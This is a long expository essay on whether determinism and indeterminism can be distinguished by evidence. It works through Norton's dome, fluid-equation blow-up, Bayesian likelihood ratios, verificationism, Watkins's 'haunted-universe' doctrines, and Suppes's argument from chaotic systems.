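# Determinism or chance: whether evidence can decide, whether the answer matters, and how to treat a question that may have no test

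## What determinism, chance and empirical undecidability mean

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Indeterminism is the opposite thesis, that the past and the laws leave at least one event open. Philosophers and scientists have argued over the two for centuries. One response is that the argument is futile, since no observation could settle it and nothing anyone predicts or does depends on it.

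That answer can mean several things, and whether it is right depends on which is meant. People also use "random", "chance" and "undecidable" in different senses within a single argument, so these terms need to be defined first.

### One future, predictable or not

Determinism concerns what follows from the present state, whether or not anyone can work it out. Suppose someone picks a secret number 256 binary digits long, seals it inside a computer, and has the computer scramble it over and over by a fixed, published rule, printing one digit per round. If the rule is a good modern cipher, nobody knows how to predict the next digit better than by guessing, short of trying some 10⁷⁷ possible secrets. Yet the secret and the rule fix every digit the machine will ever print. (Chaotic systems, in which small errors about the starting point grow quickly, frustrate prediction by another route.)

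Events that nothing fixes beforehand can also be highly predictable in total. If a fair coin is tossed a million times and nothing beforehand fixes any of the tosses, the probability that the share of heads will fall between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent is still above 99.99 per cent.

The sealed machine also shows that a random-looking record need not come from a random process. A random, or stochastic, process is a model that gives probabilities for what comes next instead of fixing it, while a record is a list of what came. The machine prints a list in which nobody can find a pattern, although chance plays no part in producing it. A random process can also produce a record that looks ordered. A fair coin gives twenty heads in a row in about one in a million sets of twenty tosses, as often as it gives any other particular sequence of that length.

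A deterministic process and a chance process can sometimes produce the same record. Werndl's handbook chapter *Determinism and Indeterminism* gives the example of nine daily temperatures in London, rounded to eight possible values. A deterministic formula that calculates tomorrow's exact temperature from today's can produce this record once its output is rounded. So can a stochastic model in which each of the eight values has two possible successors, each with probability one half. The two models give the same probabilities for every sequence of rounded readings, not just this one. Models are *observationally equivalent* when they give the same probabilities for everything in a stated class of observations. A finer thermometer would enlarge that class and might distinguish the two models. Philosophers speak of *underdetermination* when the evidence supports two incompatible theories equally.

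A formula that fixes everything gives probabilities only because the modeller assigns a probability distribution to the exact starting temperature. We can interpret that distribution as *credence*, a person's degree of belief. An *objective chance* is a probability that belongs to the world and not to someone's ignorance, such as the one-half probability of heads in a coin toss whose result nothing fixes in advance.

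Werndl thinks objective chances can exist in deterministic worlds too. Her example is a wheel of fortune with many narrow grey and white sections. The speed of the spin fixes each result, but within any small range of speeds, half end on grey, so almost any way of spinning the wheel gives grey about half the time. She takes this probability of one half to be a fact about how people spin wheels, regardless of what anyone believes. If she is right, finding an objective probability does not show that the world is indeterministic.

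### Theories and the world

Whether a given theory allows only one future is a different question from whether the world does. In *Deterministic Theories*, Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2026) trace much of the modern discussion to a definition by the philosopher David Lewis that covers both. A system of laws is deterministic if no two possible worlds that obey it share a history up to some moment and then differ. Determinism is the further claim that our world's laws form such a system. Whether a system is deterministic is a mathematical question, approached by writing down the equations, fixing the starting state and counting the solutions. Whether determinism is true also depends on what the actual laws are, which nobody can prove.

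In practice, scientists have separated the question of whether their equations are deterministic from the question of whether the world is. Werndl discusses Marij van Strien's work on nineteenth-century authors, including Poisson, who knew that some equations have several solutions for one starting state but still believed that the physical world was determined. Such equations did not require them to give up that belief. Van Strien thinks they treated determinism as something science presupposes, while Werndl suspects that the long success of deterministic equations did much to persuade them.

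Counting solutions requires a rule for when two solutions represent two different futures. Suppose a perfectly symmetrical world contains two identical ships, and its laws require exactly one to sink, but nothing determines which. It is unclear whether this counts as one possible future or two. In 1995 the philosopher Gordon Belot used a different example to argue that such matters put a formal definition of determinism out of reach. He took a set of equations from classical electromagnetism. Physicists treat certain groups of their solutions as different descriptions of one situation, and on that reading the future is unique. Belot then read the same symbols as the charges and velocities of imaginary particles, "blips". On this reading those solutions describe different motions, so the same starting state has many futures. Whether the equations are deterministic must therefore depend on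 how they are interpreted.

Halvorson and colleagues answer that Belot has described two theories. What he calls interpretation is a statement of which solutions count as the same, and that statement is itself mathematical. Once it is specified, there is a definite answer to whether the theory is deterministic. The reply seems right about theories, but it does not help anyone find out which of the two is true of the world, and they do not offer it for that purpose.

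### Norton's dome

Most people assume that Newton's mechanics is the model of a deterministic theory. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, defends a very simple counterexample. A point mass of one unit sits at rest exactly at the top of a frictionless dome. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by h = (2/3g) r^(3/2), where g is the acceleration of gravity. The pull along the slope is then √r, and Newton's second law gives

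d²r/dt² = √r

One solution is the expected one, r(t) = 0 at all times: the mass stays where it is. But there is another family, with one member for every time T from zero onwards and every direction:

r(t) = 0 for t ≤ T, and r(t) = (t − T)⁴/144 for t ≥ T

Differentiating (t − T)⁴/144 twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is also the square root of (t − T)⁴/144, as the equation requires. So the mass can rest for any length of time and then slide off without anything setting it in motion. Its acceleration is still zero at T, when it starts to move, and is positive at every later time. There is therefore no first moment of acceleration, and no instant at which a cause should have acted but didn't.

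The square root in the force law is what allows more than one future. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem, a standard result, guarantees a unique solution wherever the force satisfies a Lipschitz condition. This means that near each point, some constant K keeps the difference in force between two places below K times the distance between them. At 0.0001 units from the top, √r is 100 times the distance. At a hundred-millionth of a unit, it is 10,000 times the distance. The ratio grows without limit closer to the top, so no K is large enough. If the force depended on r instead of √r, the balance would still be precarious, but a mass exactly at rest would have only one future.

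The dome also shows that a theory can be indeterministic without involving chance. Norton points out that Newton's theory leaves the departure time open but attaches no probabilities to the possible times.

Many people think something must be wrong with this. Alexandre Korolev has suggested that Newtonian physics tacitly assumes the Lipschitz condition, and that any real surface would bend under the mass and lose the shape the example requires. Chen and Kuo (2026) proved in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome* that the example also requires a point mass. The centre of a rigid ball travels on a curve slightly above the dome, and near the top that curve falls away with the square of the distance instead of the power 3/2. The ball would therefore need infinite time to leave exact rest. This holds for any radius above zero.

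Norton thinks the critics are working backwards from a wish to save determinism, since nobody objects when textbooks use point masses and sharp edges. He also grants that no such dome can exist, because quantum mechanics forbids placing a mass exactly at rest exactly at the top, but the dome was never meant to test the world. Chen and Kuo specify which Newtonian theory has the problem. A theory of point masses on such surfaces allows many futures, while a theory that puts only rigid balls there does not. Werndl similarly concludes from the debate that there are several Newtonian theories, and that anyone asking whether Newtonian physics is deterministic has to specify which one they mean.

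### What happens when a fluid's equations break down

A much newer example comes from the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water. As long as a solution stays smooth, it is the only one from its starting state, within reasonable classes of solutions. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, announced on 20 November that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had proved that a solution that starts smooth can break down, or "blow up", after a finite time in three dimensions with no outside force. Tao reports that the proof made heavy use of AI and is in a form a computer can check.

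The breakdown of a smooth solution does not show that the equations are indeterministic. Mathematicians have known since Jean Leray's work of 1934 that solutions in a weaker sense continue for all time, but it is still open whether each starting state has only one such solution. *Navier-Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), a lecture by Javier Gómez-Serrano written up before the November proof appeared, sets out three possibilities: flows stay smooth forever, they break down but have a unique continuation, or they break down and have several. The proof rules out only the first.

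Two results give reasons to take several continuations seriously. Hou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Viscous Cascade Construction of Nonunique Leray-Hopf Solutions*, prove that a continuum of different flows can follow from a velocity field that is smooth except at one point, where ever smaller swirls nest inside each other. Cadiot, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in the second part of *On the non-uniqueness of solutions*, get two flows from one rough start. Their mechanism recalls the dome, since the difference between the flows is exactly zero at the beginning and then grows. They also explain why this does not carry over to smooth starts, where uniqueness can fail only after a blow-up.

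For a related equation, the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation, Dahne and Šverák (2026), in *Non-uniqueness for the Complex Ginzburg-Landau Equation*, proved the full sequence, in which a smooth solution blows up and then continues in at least two ways. Their starting state has infinite energy, a restriction they expect to remove. They caution that non-uniqueness in Navier–Stokes might require such special conditions that typical flows never meet it. If it did occur there, they would call the equations an incomplete model and look to the next layer of physics for what happens. That would be sensible, since a failure of the fluid equations would not show that water molecules move by chance.

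### Meaningless, undecidable, idle

Mathematics can settle what a theory allows, but the sceptical answer is about the world. It commonly combines three complaints. The first is that the question is meaningless, so neither answer means anything. The second is that the question is *empirically undecidable*: no observation could favour one answer over the other. (Logicians use "undecidable" in a different sense.) The third is that the question is *practically idle*: no reasonable decision would change with the answer.

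A question can have no answer and still matter in practice. For example, the question "What is the solar time exactly at the North Pole?" has no answer, because solar time depends on longitude and every meridian meets at the pole. More evidence would not help, since there are no rival answers to choose between. But people at a polar camp must still choose a clock to follow, and their choice changes everyone's day.

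Suppose a dying woman silently decides which of her two nieces should have her ring, tells nobody, and leaves no trace of the decision. There is a fact about which niece she chose, and a conscientious executor would act on it, but no evidence will ever show what it was. Or suppose someone asks whether the number of rice grains in a certain jar is odd or even. The question is meaningful and anyone can settle it by counting, but nobody has any reason to care about the answer.

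So an argument for one complaint does not establish the others. Someone who holds that determinism is meaningless cannot also complain that evidence fails to decide between it and its rival, because on that view there is no rival. Showing that evidence cannot decide the question also does not show whether anything depends on the answer.

Undecidability also comes in degrees. A question may be untestable today, as when no thermometer is precise enough to distinguish the two London models. Even then, Werndl argues, evidence can indirectly favour one model. If the deterministic formula followed from a well-confirmed theory of fluids and the stochastic model did not, data about other fluids would favour the formula. Better instruments could also settle the choice, in favour of the deterministic model if they kept revealing finer states, or of the stochastic model if they showed that only eight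 states exist.

A stronger kind of untestability is conditional on a theory: if the theory is true, no test is possible. On the standard account of an expanding universe, light that leaves sufficiently distant galaxies today will never reach us, so nobody on Earth can ever see what is happening there now. That limit is as certain as the theory behind it. Some versions of quantum mechanics imply similar conditional limits. The claim that no evidence at all could settle a question goes much further, because it must hold whichever theory is true, including theories nobody has thought of yet. Showing that today's instruments or today's physics cannot settle the question does not establish that claim.

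### What a likelihood ratio of 1 does

Bayes' rule makes the idea of evidence that favours neither side exact. Write D for determinism, I for indeterminism and E for some evidence. In its odds form the rule is

P(D | E) / P(I | E) = [P(E | D) / P(E | I)] × [P(D) / P(I)]

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

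Suppose someone starts with a credence of 30 per cent in determinism, which is odds of 3 to 7. If an observation is equally probable on both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 7. A million more observations of the same kind would still leave the credence at 30 per cent. This holds only if the ratio is exactly 1. If each observation had a ratio of 1.01 in favour of determinism, a thousand of them would multiply the odds by about 21,000, to roughly 9,000 to 1.

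For the London record, the true ratio of the probabilities under the two models is 1. On the stochastic model, the first reading has probability 1/8 and each of the next eight has probability 1/2, so the whole record has probability 1/2,048. On the deterministic formula, the starting temperatures that lead to this record also have a total probability of 1/2,048. Rounded readings of this sort will never show which of the two is correct.

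Both of those, however, are specific theories that make numerical predictions. *Bare determinism*, the general thesis that specifies no particular laws, is harder to test. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. That counts heavily against Newton's theory but not against bare determinism, since other deterministic laws may fit. *Bare indeterminism* is just as hard to test. A thousand heads in a row would discredit the hypothesis that a coin is fair, but not the thesis that some event, somewhere, is undetermined.

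What probability does bare determinism give to the London record, then? None, until someone says which deterministic laws are in the running and how plausible each of them is:

P(E | D) = Σ P(E | Lᵢ) × P(Lᵢ | D)

Here the Lᵢ are the candidate laws, each with its own probability distribution over starting states. Bare indeterminism needs a weighted average of the same kind. A sceptic who holds that no evidence could favour either side therefore has to show that the two averages are equal for every possible record. Showing that each side can accommodate any record after the fact is not enough, because a hypothesis that does so may still have given the record a tiny probability beforehand.

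## The view that the question is empty

The most radical way to dismiss the dispute is to deny that it has any content. On this view, "everything is determined" and "some things happen by chance" are just two ways of talking, and people who think they disagree expect exactly the same things to happen. Pragmatists and logical empiricists have given several arguments for this, some about meaning in general and others about determinism in particular.

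### What difference would an answer make?

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set out the rule behind most later versions, now called the pragmatic maxim, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). Under this rule, the meaning of an idea consists only of the effects "that might conceivably have practical bearings" which we take its object to have. Calling a diamond hard, for example, means expecting that few things will scratch it. Peirce applied the rule most harshly to the Catholic doctrine that communion wine is literally blood. He thought it foolish for Catholics and Protestants to imagine that they disagree about what is in the cup if they expect it to have the same perceptible effects, in this life and the next.

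Peirce also applied the maxim to a man who is ashamed of something he did and wonders whether he could have resisted. Peirce thought this was a question about how to arrange the facts. To show that the man did wrong, one can say that he would have done otherwise had he willed to. It is equally true that a strong enough temptation, once at work, has its effect however much he struggles, and one can say this to show the temptation's strength. Peirce held generally that what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is not a question of fact. He held, for example, that if a diamond formed inside a cotton cushion and burned up before anything touched it, calling it soft would be an awkward use of words but not a factual error.

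Determinists think that if the same past happened again, the same future would follow. The past does not repeat, so we cannot test this claim, and determinists and their opponents seem to have nothing to disagree about.

Peirce's maxim covers effects in any conceivable circumstances, however improbable. A second run of history from the same state is conceivable, and anyone watching could see a different outcome. So determinism has meaning under the maxim as he worded it, and is empty only if we add his claim that calling an untested diamond hard or soft is just a choice of words. Peirce withdrew that claim in 1905, after years of arguing that absolute chance exists in nature.

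The 1878 essay also expresses the hope that inquiry, carried far enough, would answer any question with a clear meaning. Anyone who shares this hope cannot call a question both meaningful and forever undecidable. They must hold that the question of determinism is either empty or one that evidence would eventually answer.

William James made the maxim into a test for settling disputes. His example, in the lecture *What Pragmatism Means*, is a squirrel clinging to a tree trunk while a man runs round the tree trying to see it. The squirrel moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. James's companions on a camping trip argued fiercely about whether the man, who goes round the tree, also goes round the squirrel. James told them that it depended on what they meant by "going round", and that separating the two possible meanings would leave them nothing to argue about. If it means being north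 of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, behind it and on its other side, he doesn't, because the squirrel's belly faces him throughout.

Some arguments about chance are only about words. Two people who agree about how the sealed cipher machine works can still disagree about whether its output is random, if one means unpredictable and the other means not fixed by a rule. But defining the terms does not end the argument over determinism, and James never thought it did. In *Pragmatism* (1907), which contains the squirrel lecture, he took free will to mean that the world can produce real novelty, so that the future may improve on the past. The question of determinism therefore passed his test, because the answer affects what people may hope for and, as he had argued earlier, whether regret makes sense.

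A critic can object that hope is an effect of believing a doctrine and would be the same if the doctrine were false. Peirce's maxim concerns the effects of the thing believed in, while James often counted the effects of the belief as well. Anyone using James's test to dismiss determinism must first narrow the test to exclude the effects of belief.

### Could anything break the law of causality?

The physicist Philipp Frank belonged to the Vienna Circle, the group most closely associated with logical empiricism. Logical empiricists admit a statement into science only if logic or experience can justify it. Frank examined the law of causality in a 1907 essay, reprinted in *Modern Science and Its Philosophy* (Frank, 1949). As he stated the law, if a state A of the universe is once followed by a state B, then B will follow whenever A occurs.

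The law of causality says that the same state is always followed by the same result, so testing it requires knowing when a state has recurred. Two iron rods lying side by side on a table stay where they are. If one is replaced with a magnetised rod that looks exactly the same, the two move together. We then say that the states only looked alike, and add magnetisation to the properties that make up a state, instead of concluding that the law has failed. If we always respond like this, the law can never fail, because "the same state" has come to mean "a state with the same result". Frank concluded that the law was a disguised definition, which experience could neither confirm nor disprove.

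Bertrand Russell, in *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem*, wanted philosophers to drop the word "cause" altogether. He also found a mathematical way to make determinism trivial. For any record of a thousand coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, some polynomial of degree 999 or less reproduces the results exactly. Similarly, some function of time, perhaps an infinitely complicated one, gives the state of the universe at every moment. If any such function counts as a law, every possible history is deterministic, so learning that ours is deterministic tells us nothing.

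Albert Einstein, writing to Frank about the 1907 essay, agreed that nothing could ever prove a violation of the law, since we can always adjust our terminology to save it. But the adjustments might make the terminology hopelessly complicated. In practice we need only a few variables to tell when a state has recurred, and that is a fact about nature, not a matter of convention. The same reply works against Russell's function. Every possible history fits some formula, but simple laws determine everything that happens in only some of them.

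This seems to meet the charge of emptiness, though it relies on the word "simple", which Frank complained that nobody had made precise. He still accepted Einstein's point, and later treated determinism as something that can hold for one choice of variables and fail for another. In classical physics, a marksman can bring shots as close to the centre of a target as desired by refining the aim, but in quantum theory no refinement will reduce the scatter of a beam of electrons below a certain level. Frank accepted that atomic physics is, in this sense, no longer deterministic in the way classical mechanics was. Stöltzner (2002), in *Vienna Indeterminism II*, finds that Frank and the mathematician Richard von Mises took indeterminism in physics seriously even before quantum mechanics. The Viennese tradition did reject a final metaphysical decision between determinism and indeterminism.

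Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, proposed in 1931 that the principle of causality is an instruction to keep looking for laws that predict what happens. An instruction can be good or bad, but not true or false. Schlick thought quantum mechanics had shown this one to be useless beyond a certain precision. But something about the world must make it useless there, presumably the lack of any law that predicts those outcomes. The claim that there is no such law can be true or false, and it is very close to what indeterminists believe.

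### The verification principle

Other arguments start from a general theory of meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick*, Schlick held in 1932 that the meaning of a statement consists entirely in what would verify it in experience. Any logically conceivable verification was enough, so people could talk sensibly about mountains on the far side of the moon, which nobody had yet seen. A. J. Ayer made the idea famous in English in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). If no conceivable observation bears on determinism, the principle implies that the sentence "everything is determined" has no factual meaning, rather than being false or unknowable.

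The best-known objection is that the principle fails its own test. The claim that only verifiable or analytic statements have factual meaning does not seem to be analytic (true by virtue of its words), and no observation verifies it. Its defenders can present it as a definition or a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful". That removes the contradiction, but anyone interested in determinism can then decline the proposal.

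It is also hard to make the principle exclude the right sentences. If verification has to be conclusive, the laws of science are meaningless too, since no number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black. One white raven would prove that some raven is not black, so that sentence would be meaningful while its denial was not. This is absurd, because anyone who understands a sentence understands its denial.

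Ayer therefore required only that a statement, combined with other premises, imply some observation that those premises did not imply alone. In *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins recounts the problem with this requirement, which is that any sentence can meet it. Ayer's own example of nonsense, "The Absolute is lazy", can be combined with the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white". Together they imply "this is white", which neither implies alone.

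Ayer's second edition required the added premises to be analytic or verifiable themselves. Watkins thought this worked, but the logician Alonzo Church had shown in 1949 that it didn't. Church's method is easiest to see with an example:

"Either the kettle is not hot and the cup is blue, or the door is open and the Absolute is not lazy."

If we add the observation that the kettle is hot, it follows that the door is open, so this strange sentence counts as verifiable. If we instead add "The Absolute is lazy", that rules out the second half, so the cup must be blue. The strange sentence did not imply this by itself, so "The Absolute is lazy" counts as verifiable after all.

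These failures remove a general reason for calling determinism meaningless, but they do not show that it is meaningful. Critics who call it meaningless now need an argument about determinism itself.

### Questions inside a framework and questions about it

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Vienna Circle, distinguished questions asked within a framework from questions asked about the framework itself. A framework is a way of speaking with its own rules for settling questions. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is internal to the framework of numbers, and a proof settles it. "Are there really numbers?", asked by a philosopher who already knows the proof, is external. Carnap thought such a question had no true or false answer and could only be a clumsy way of asking whether to adopt the framework, a practical choice that depends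 on how convenient and fruitful the framework is.

Someone could treat determinism the same way. A meteorologist using deterministic equations can ask what fixed Tuesday's temperature, and one using a stochastic model can ask how probable that temperature was. Each question has an answer within its framework. Whether the temperature was really fixed is a question that belongs to neither framework, and on Carnap's view it could only be a request for advice about which model to use.

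W. V. Quine denied that there is a sharp line between choosing a language and forming a belief about the world. On his account, which Watkins quotes, we can test our statements against experience only as a body, so we change a framework for the same kind of reason that we change a theory. Einstein's letter to Frank suggests a similar answer. Carnap granted that how well a framework works is a matter of fact, but denied that working well is evidence of its truth. That denial is hard to accept in the case of determinism, because if better thermometers kept producing data that favoured the deterministic model, as Werndl imagines, most people would take this as a discovery about the weather.

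In a 1966 book, Carnap called determinism a thesis about the causal structure of the world, and he thought modern physics counted against it. He did not use the distinction to dismiss determinism.

### All and some

A further argument needs no theory of meaning, only the logical form of the sentence "Every event has some cause":

∀x ∃y C(y, x)

Determinism is the claim that for every event x there is some y that causes it. Watkins calls sentences of this form "all-and-some" statements. "Cause" here must mean something that fixes the event, since indeterminism allows causes that only make an event more probable.

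Suppose a radium atom decays at seven minutes past noon, while the atom next to it does not. A physicist compares their temperature, pressure and magnetic surroundings and finds no difference. This does not refute determinism, which implies only that there is some cause, and the cause may be something nobody has thought of measuring. Finding a cause, such as a faint tremor that comes before every decay, would not verify determinism either, because determinism is about all events and another event may have no cause.

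Indeterminism is no better off. Its claim is that for some event, nothing is its cause:

∃x ∀y ¬C(y, x)

Verifying the claim that some events have no cause would require ruling out every possible cause of a particular event, and refuting it would require finding the cause of every event.

Some sentences of this form can be tested. Watkins compares "Everybody has a mother" with "Everybody has a soul-mate". We know how to trace a person's life back to an umbilical cord, and if the trail led to a test tube instead, the first claim would be false. Nobody knows where to look for a soul-mate, so failing to find one does not refute the second. Bare determinism is like the soul-mate claim, whereas "Every radium decay has a cause in the temperature of the sample" can be tested because it specifies where to look.

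Watkins explains the difference with a mermaid. If she is somewhere in a region and I search a random tenth of it, my chance of seeing her is 0.1. As the region grows and my search does not, that chance shrinks towards zero. If I search a fraction f of the region, the probability of finding nothing is 1 − f if she is there and 1 if she is not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 − f. After an unsuccessful search of nine tenths of the region, the ratio is 0.1, which is substantial evidence against her being there, but after a millionth it is 0.999999, which is almost none.

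Watkins concludes that with no boundary, the expectation is zero. This goes too far, because it assumes that the mermaid is equally likely to be anywhere in an infinite region, which no ordinary probability distribution allows. People also don't consider all places equally likely. Someone who thinks the cause of a decay is more likely to lie inside the atom than in a distant galaxy should become less confident that there is a cause when a thorough search of the atom finds nothing. The argument from logical form rules out proof and disproof but still allows evidence to make one side more probable, which is roughly how Hans Reichenbach answered the positivists.

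### Haunted universes

Watkins accepted that determinism is untestable, but denied that this makes it empty. He compared it to the belief that a house is haunted. Rustling noises and a moving shape seem to support the belief, while a quiet night does not refute it, since ghosts are often invisible. He called determinism a "haunted-universe" doctrine, according to which hidden laws govern everything that looks irregular. Science has given us glimpses of such laws, and where we see none, a determinist can always say they are still undiscovered.

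Watkins argued that such doctrines have content because they exclude other claims. No number of failed attempts to dissolve gold would refute "Every substance has a solvent", but the doctrine contradicts "Gold is insoluble", a scientific hypothesis that one successful experiment would refute. Similarly, determinism contradicts "Nothing fixes when a radium atom decays", which the discovery of a reliable predictor would refute. Watkins thought it very strange to hold that a meaningless sentence could contradict a meaningful one. The doctrines cannot be definitions either, because a definition does not conflict with any factual hypothesis. He concluded that they are true or false, though only an omniscient mind would know which.

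Carl Hempel (1958), a leading logical empiricist whose theory of confirmation Watkins had attacked, replied that these arguments gave no sound basis for a class of factual statements that are not empirical. The disagreement is partly about the word "empirical". Hempel had counted "Every substance is soluble in some solvent" as empirical because observations could support it or count against it. The sentence has a meaning on either classification, so neither classification supports the claim that determinism is meaningless.

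Watkins also thought that these doctrines can direct research, because they rule out certain hypotheses. He granted that a scientist's determinism often works more like a resolve to look for causes than like a belief that they exist. That resolve sometimes leads to a discovery. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the deviation had a cause, calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to produce it, and wrote to the Berlin Observatory. Johann Galle, an astronomer there, found Neptune in 1846 on the first night of looking, within a degree of the predicted place.

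Early in the twentieth century, physicists heated, cooled and compressed radioactive substances without finding anything that changed the rate of decay. In 1905 Egon von Schweidler, in Vienna, assumed that every atom of a given kind has the same fixed probability of decaying in the next second, and set aside the question of what triggers each decay. On this assumption, the number of decays should fluctuate by a calculable amount. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger tested such fluctuations in 1910 by counting about 10,000 alpha particles, which some decaying atoms emit, over 2,608 short intervals, an average of 3.87 per interval. If the particles arrive by chance, about 54 intervals (2,608 × e^−3.87) should contain none. They found 57.

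Neither prediction followed from the doctrine alone. Le Verrier needed Newton's law of gravitation, and von Schweidler's assumption could be correct for counting purposes even if a hidden cause triggered each atom's decay. The doctrines instead influenced which hypotheses people bothered to write down.

That influence shows that people used the idea, but not which doctrine is true. Jonathan Bennett, in *The Status of Determinism*, considers the proposal that we should always assume there is an explanation, as good advice without risk. He contrasts it with advising prospectors to assume that there is gold in every river bed, which would make them work harder but also lead them into error, since some river beds are known to contain none. The assumption that everything has an explanation cannot be shown to be false in that way, but it can still waste people's effort if it keeps them searching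 for triggers when they could be measuring fluctuations.

### A rule about what to take seriously

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross defend a weaker descendant of verificationism. They do not call a hypothesis meaningless if scientists now roughly agree that it is beyond our capacity to investigate, but they say nobody should take it seriously. One of their examples is the suggestion that Elvis caused the Big Bang. If physics implies that no information could reach us from the other side of the Big Bang, there is no evidence against this suggestion only because there could be no evidence either way. Ladyman and Ross consider it a waste of time, even though everyone understands it.

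A rule about how to spend intellectual effort avoids most of the trouble with the verification principle. It does not have to be verifiable, and it needs no logical formula for separating sense from nonsense, because it relies on the sciences to determine what can be investigated. Its verdicts therefore hold only as long as the science does. The rule may also be too strict. Cosmologists reasonably believe that galaxies whose present light will never reach us still exist, because well-tested theories imply it. Presumably the rule has to be limited to guesses that no accepted theory implies.

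Ladyman and Ross add a second requirement, that a metaphysical hypothesis should bear on how at least two specific scientific hypotheses are related. Bare determinism has difficulty meeting this requirement because it includes no particular laws to connect with anything, though a specific deterministic theory may well meet it.

Their first rule would set aside the general question of determinism if physicists broadly agreed on a theory that put the answer out of reach, but physicists have no such agreement. Some versions of quantum mechanics are deterministic and others are not, and some of these rivals make different predictions that physicists can test in the laboratory.

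## The view that no observation can decide it

Someone can accept that determinism is either true or false and still hold that nobody will ever find out which. The American philosopher Patrick Suppes gave this position its best-known modern defence. In *The Transcendental Character of Determinism* (1993), he argued that the general thesis that the universe is deterministic and the thesis that it is not both go far beyond what facts and theories can support.

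He based this on mathematical theorems rather than a theory of meaning. According to these theorems, some systems obeying Newton's laws yield the same observations as some games of chance. He reasoned that if both kinds of process can produce the same data, we cannot tell from the data which kind produced them. The scope of this argument depends on which systems the theorems cover and what counts as the same observations.

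### A fixed rule that imitates a coin

The simplest example is the doubling map. Take a number x between 0 and 1, double it, and subtract 1 if the result is 1 or more:

x → 2x mod 1

The rule is deterministic. But an observer might be unable to see the number and learn only whether it lies in the left half of the interval (below 0.5) or the right half. Here are ten values from each of two starting points that differ by 0.001.

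| Step | Starting at 0.370 | Half | Starting at 0.371 | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.370 | left | 0.371 | left |
| 2 | 0.740 | right | 0.742 | right |
| 3 | 0.480 | left | 0.484 | left |
| 4 | 0.960 | right | 0.968 | right |
| 5 | 0.920 | right | 0.936 | right |
| 6 | 0.840 | right | 0.872 | right |
| 7 | 0.680 | right | 0.744 | right |
| 8 | 0.360 | left | 0.488 | left |
| 9 | 0.720 | right | 0.976 | right |
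| 10 | 0.440 | left | 0.952 | right |

Every step doubles the gap between the two numbers. By the tenth value it has grown from 0.001 to 0.512, and the records part.

In binary, doubling a number moves every digit one place to the left, and subtracting 1 deletes the digit that has crossed the point. The first digit after the point is 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half, so the observer reads off the digits of the starting number one at a time. If a record begins left, right, left, the starting number begins 0.010 in binary and lies between 0.25 and 0.375, an interval of length 1/8. Each possible record of n letters likewise corresponds to one interval of length 1/2ⁿ.

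If the starting number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each record of n letters has probability 1/2ⁿ, the same as any sequence of n independent tosses of a fair coin. This is true for every n, so any statistical test would give each result with the same probability for the rule as for the coin.

As with the London temperatures, the probabilities come only from the spread of starting points. A number that starts at exactly 1/3 alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, giving left, right, left, right without end.

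### One law, every sequence

The doubling map is only arithmetic, and Suppes wanted an example from mechanics. He used a special case of the three-body problem, which is to calculate how three bodies move under each other's gravity. Two stars of equal mass orbit each other in ellipses. A speck of dust, too light to affect them, moves up and down the line through their centre of mass at right angles to the plane of their orbits. By symmetry, it never leaves that line.

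We can record the time between successive crossings of the plane in whole units, dropping any fractions. The Russian mathematicians Sitnikov and Alekseev proved that if the ellipses are elongated, but not too much, there is a whole number α such that, for every infinite sequence of whole numbers that are all at least α, some starting state of the dust produces exactly that sequence of times.

If α were 20, we could let 21 stand for heads and 22 for tails. Every infinite sequence of heads and tails, including any that a real coin might produce, would then match the timetable of some speck of dust obeying Newton's laws. Suppes points out that with more numbers in the code, a speck's timetable could encode all the books in the Library of Congress and the Bibliothèque Nationale, one after another. On reflection, he did not find this too surprising, because a continuous range of starting states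 can encode any information.

This challenges Einstein's answer to the charge that determinism is trivial. His answer relied on the idea that simple laws fit only some histories. Here the law is about as simple as any in physics, yet it allows every sequence, because the starting state contains all the complexity.

The theorem is weaker than the coin result in one respect. It proves that a suitable starting state exists for each sequence, even a thousand heads in a row, but it gives no probability for any of them, so it supplies no likelihood ratio. Suppes also knew of no other physical system for which anyone had worked out such a result, and he warned that getting from chaos to strict randomness takes a further mathematical argument.

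### The billiard table

Suppes rested his main argument on a theorem by the mathematician Donald Ornstein, and its simplest physical example is a billiard table. On an ordinary rectangular table without friction, a ball can repeat the same circuit forever, and two balls on nearly parallel paths stay nearly parallel when they bounce off a straight side. If a round obstacle is fixed in the middle, the same two balls strike its curved surface at different angles and fly apart. After several bounces, a tiny difference in their starting positions becomes a large one.

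As Suppes states the theorem, some processes can be analysed equally well as deterministic systems of classical mechanics or as semi-Markov processes, "no matter how many observations are made". A semi-Markov process is a chance process that waits in one of a finite number of states and then jumps to another, with probabilities that depend on the state it is leaving. A rolling ball, described this way, sits in one small region for a moment and then jumps to the next by chance.

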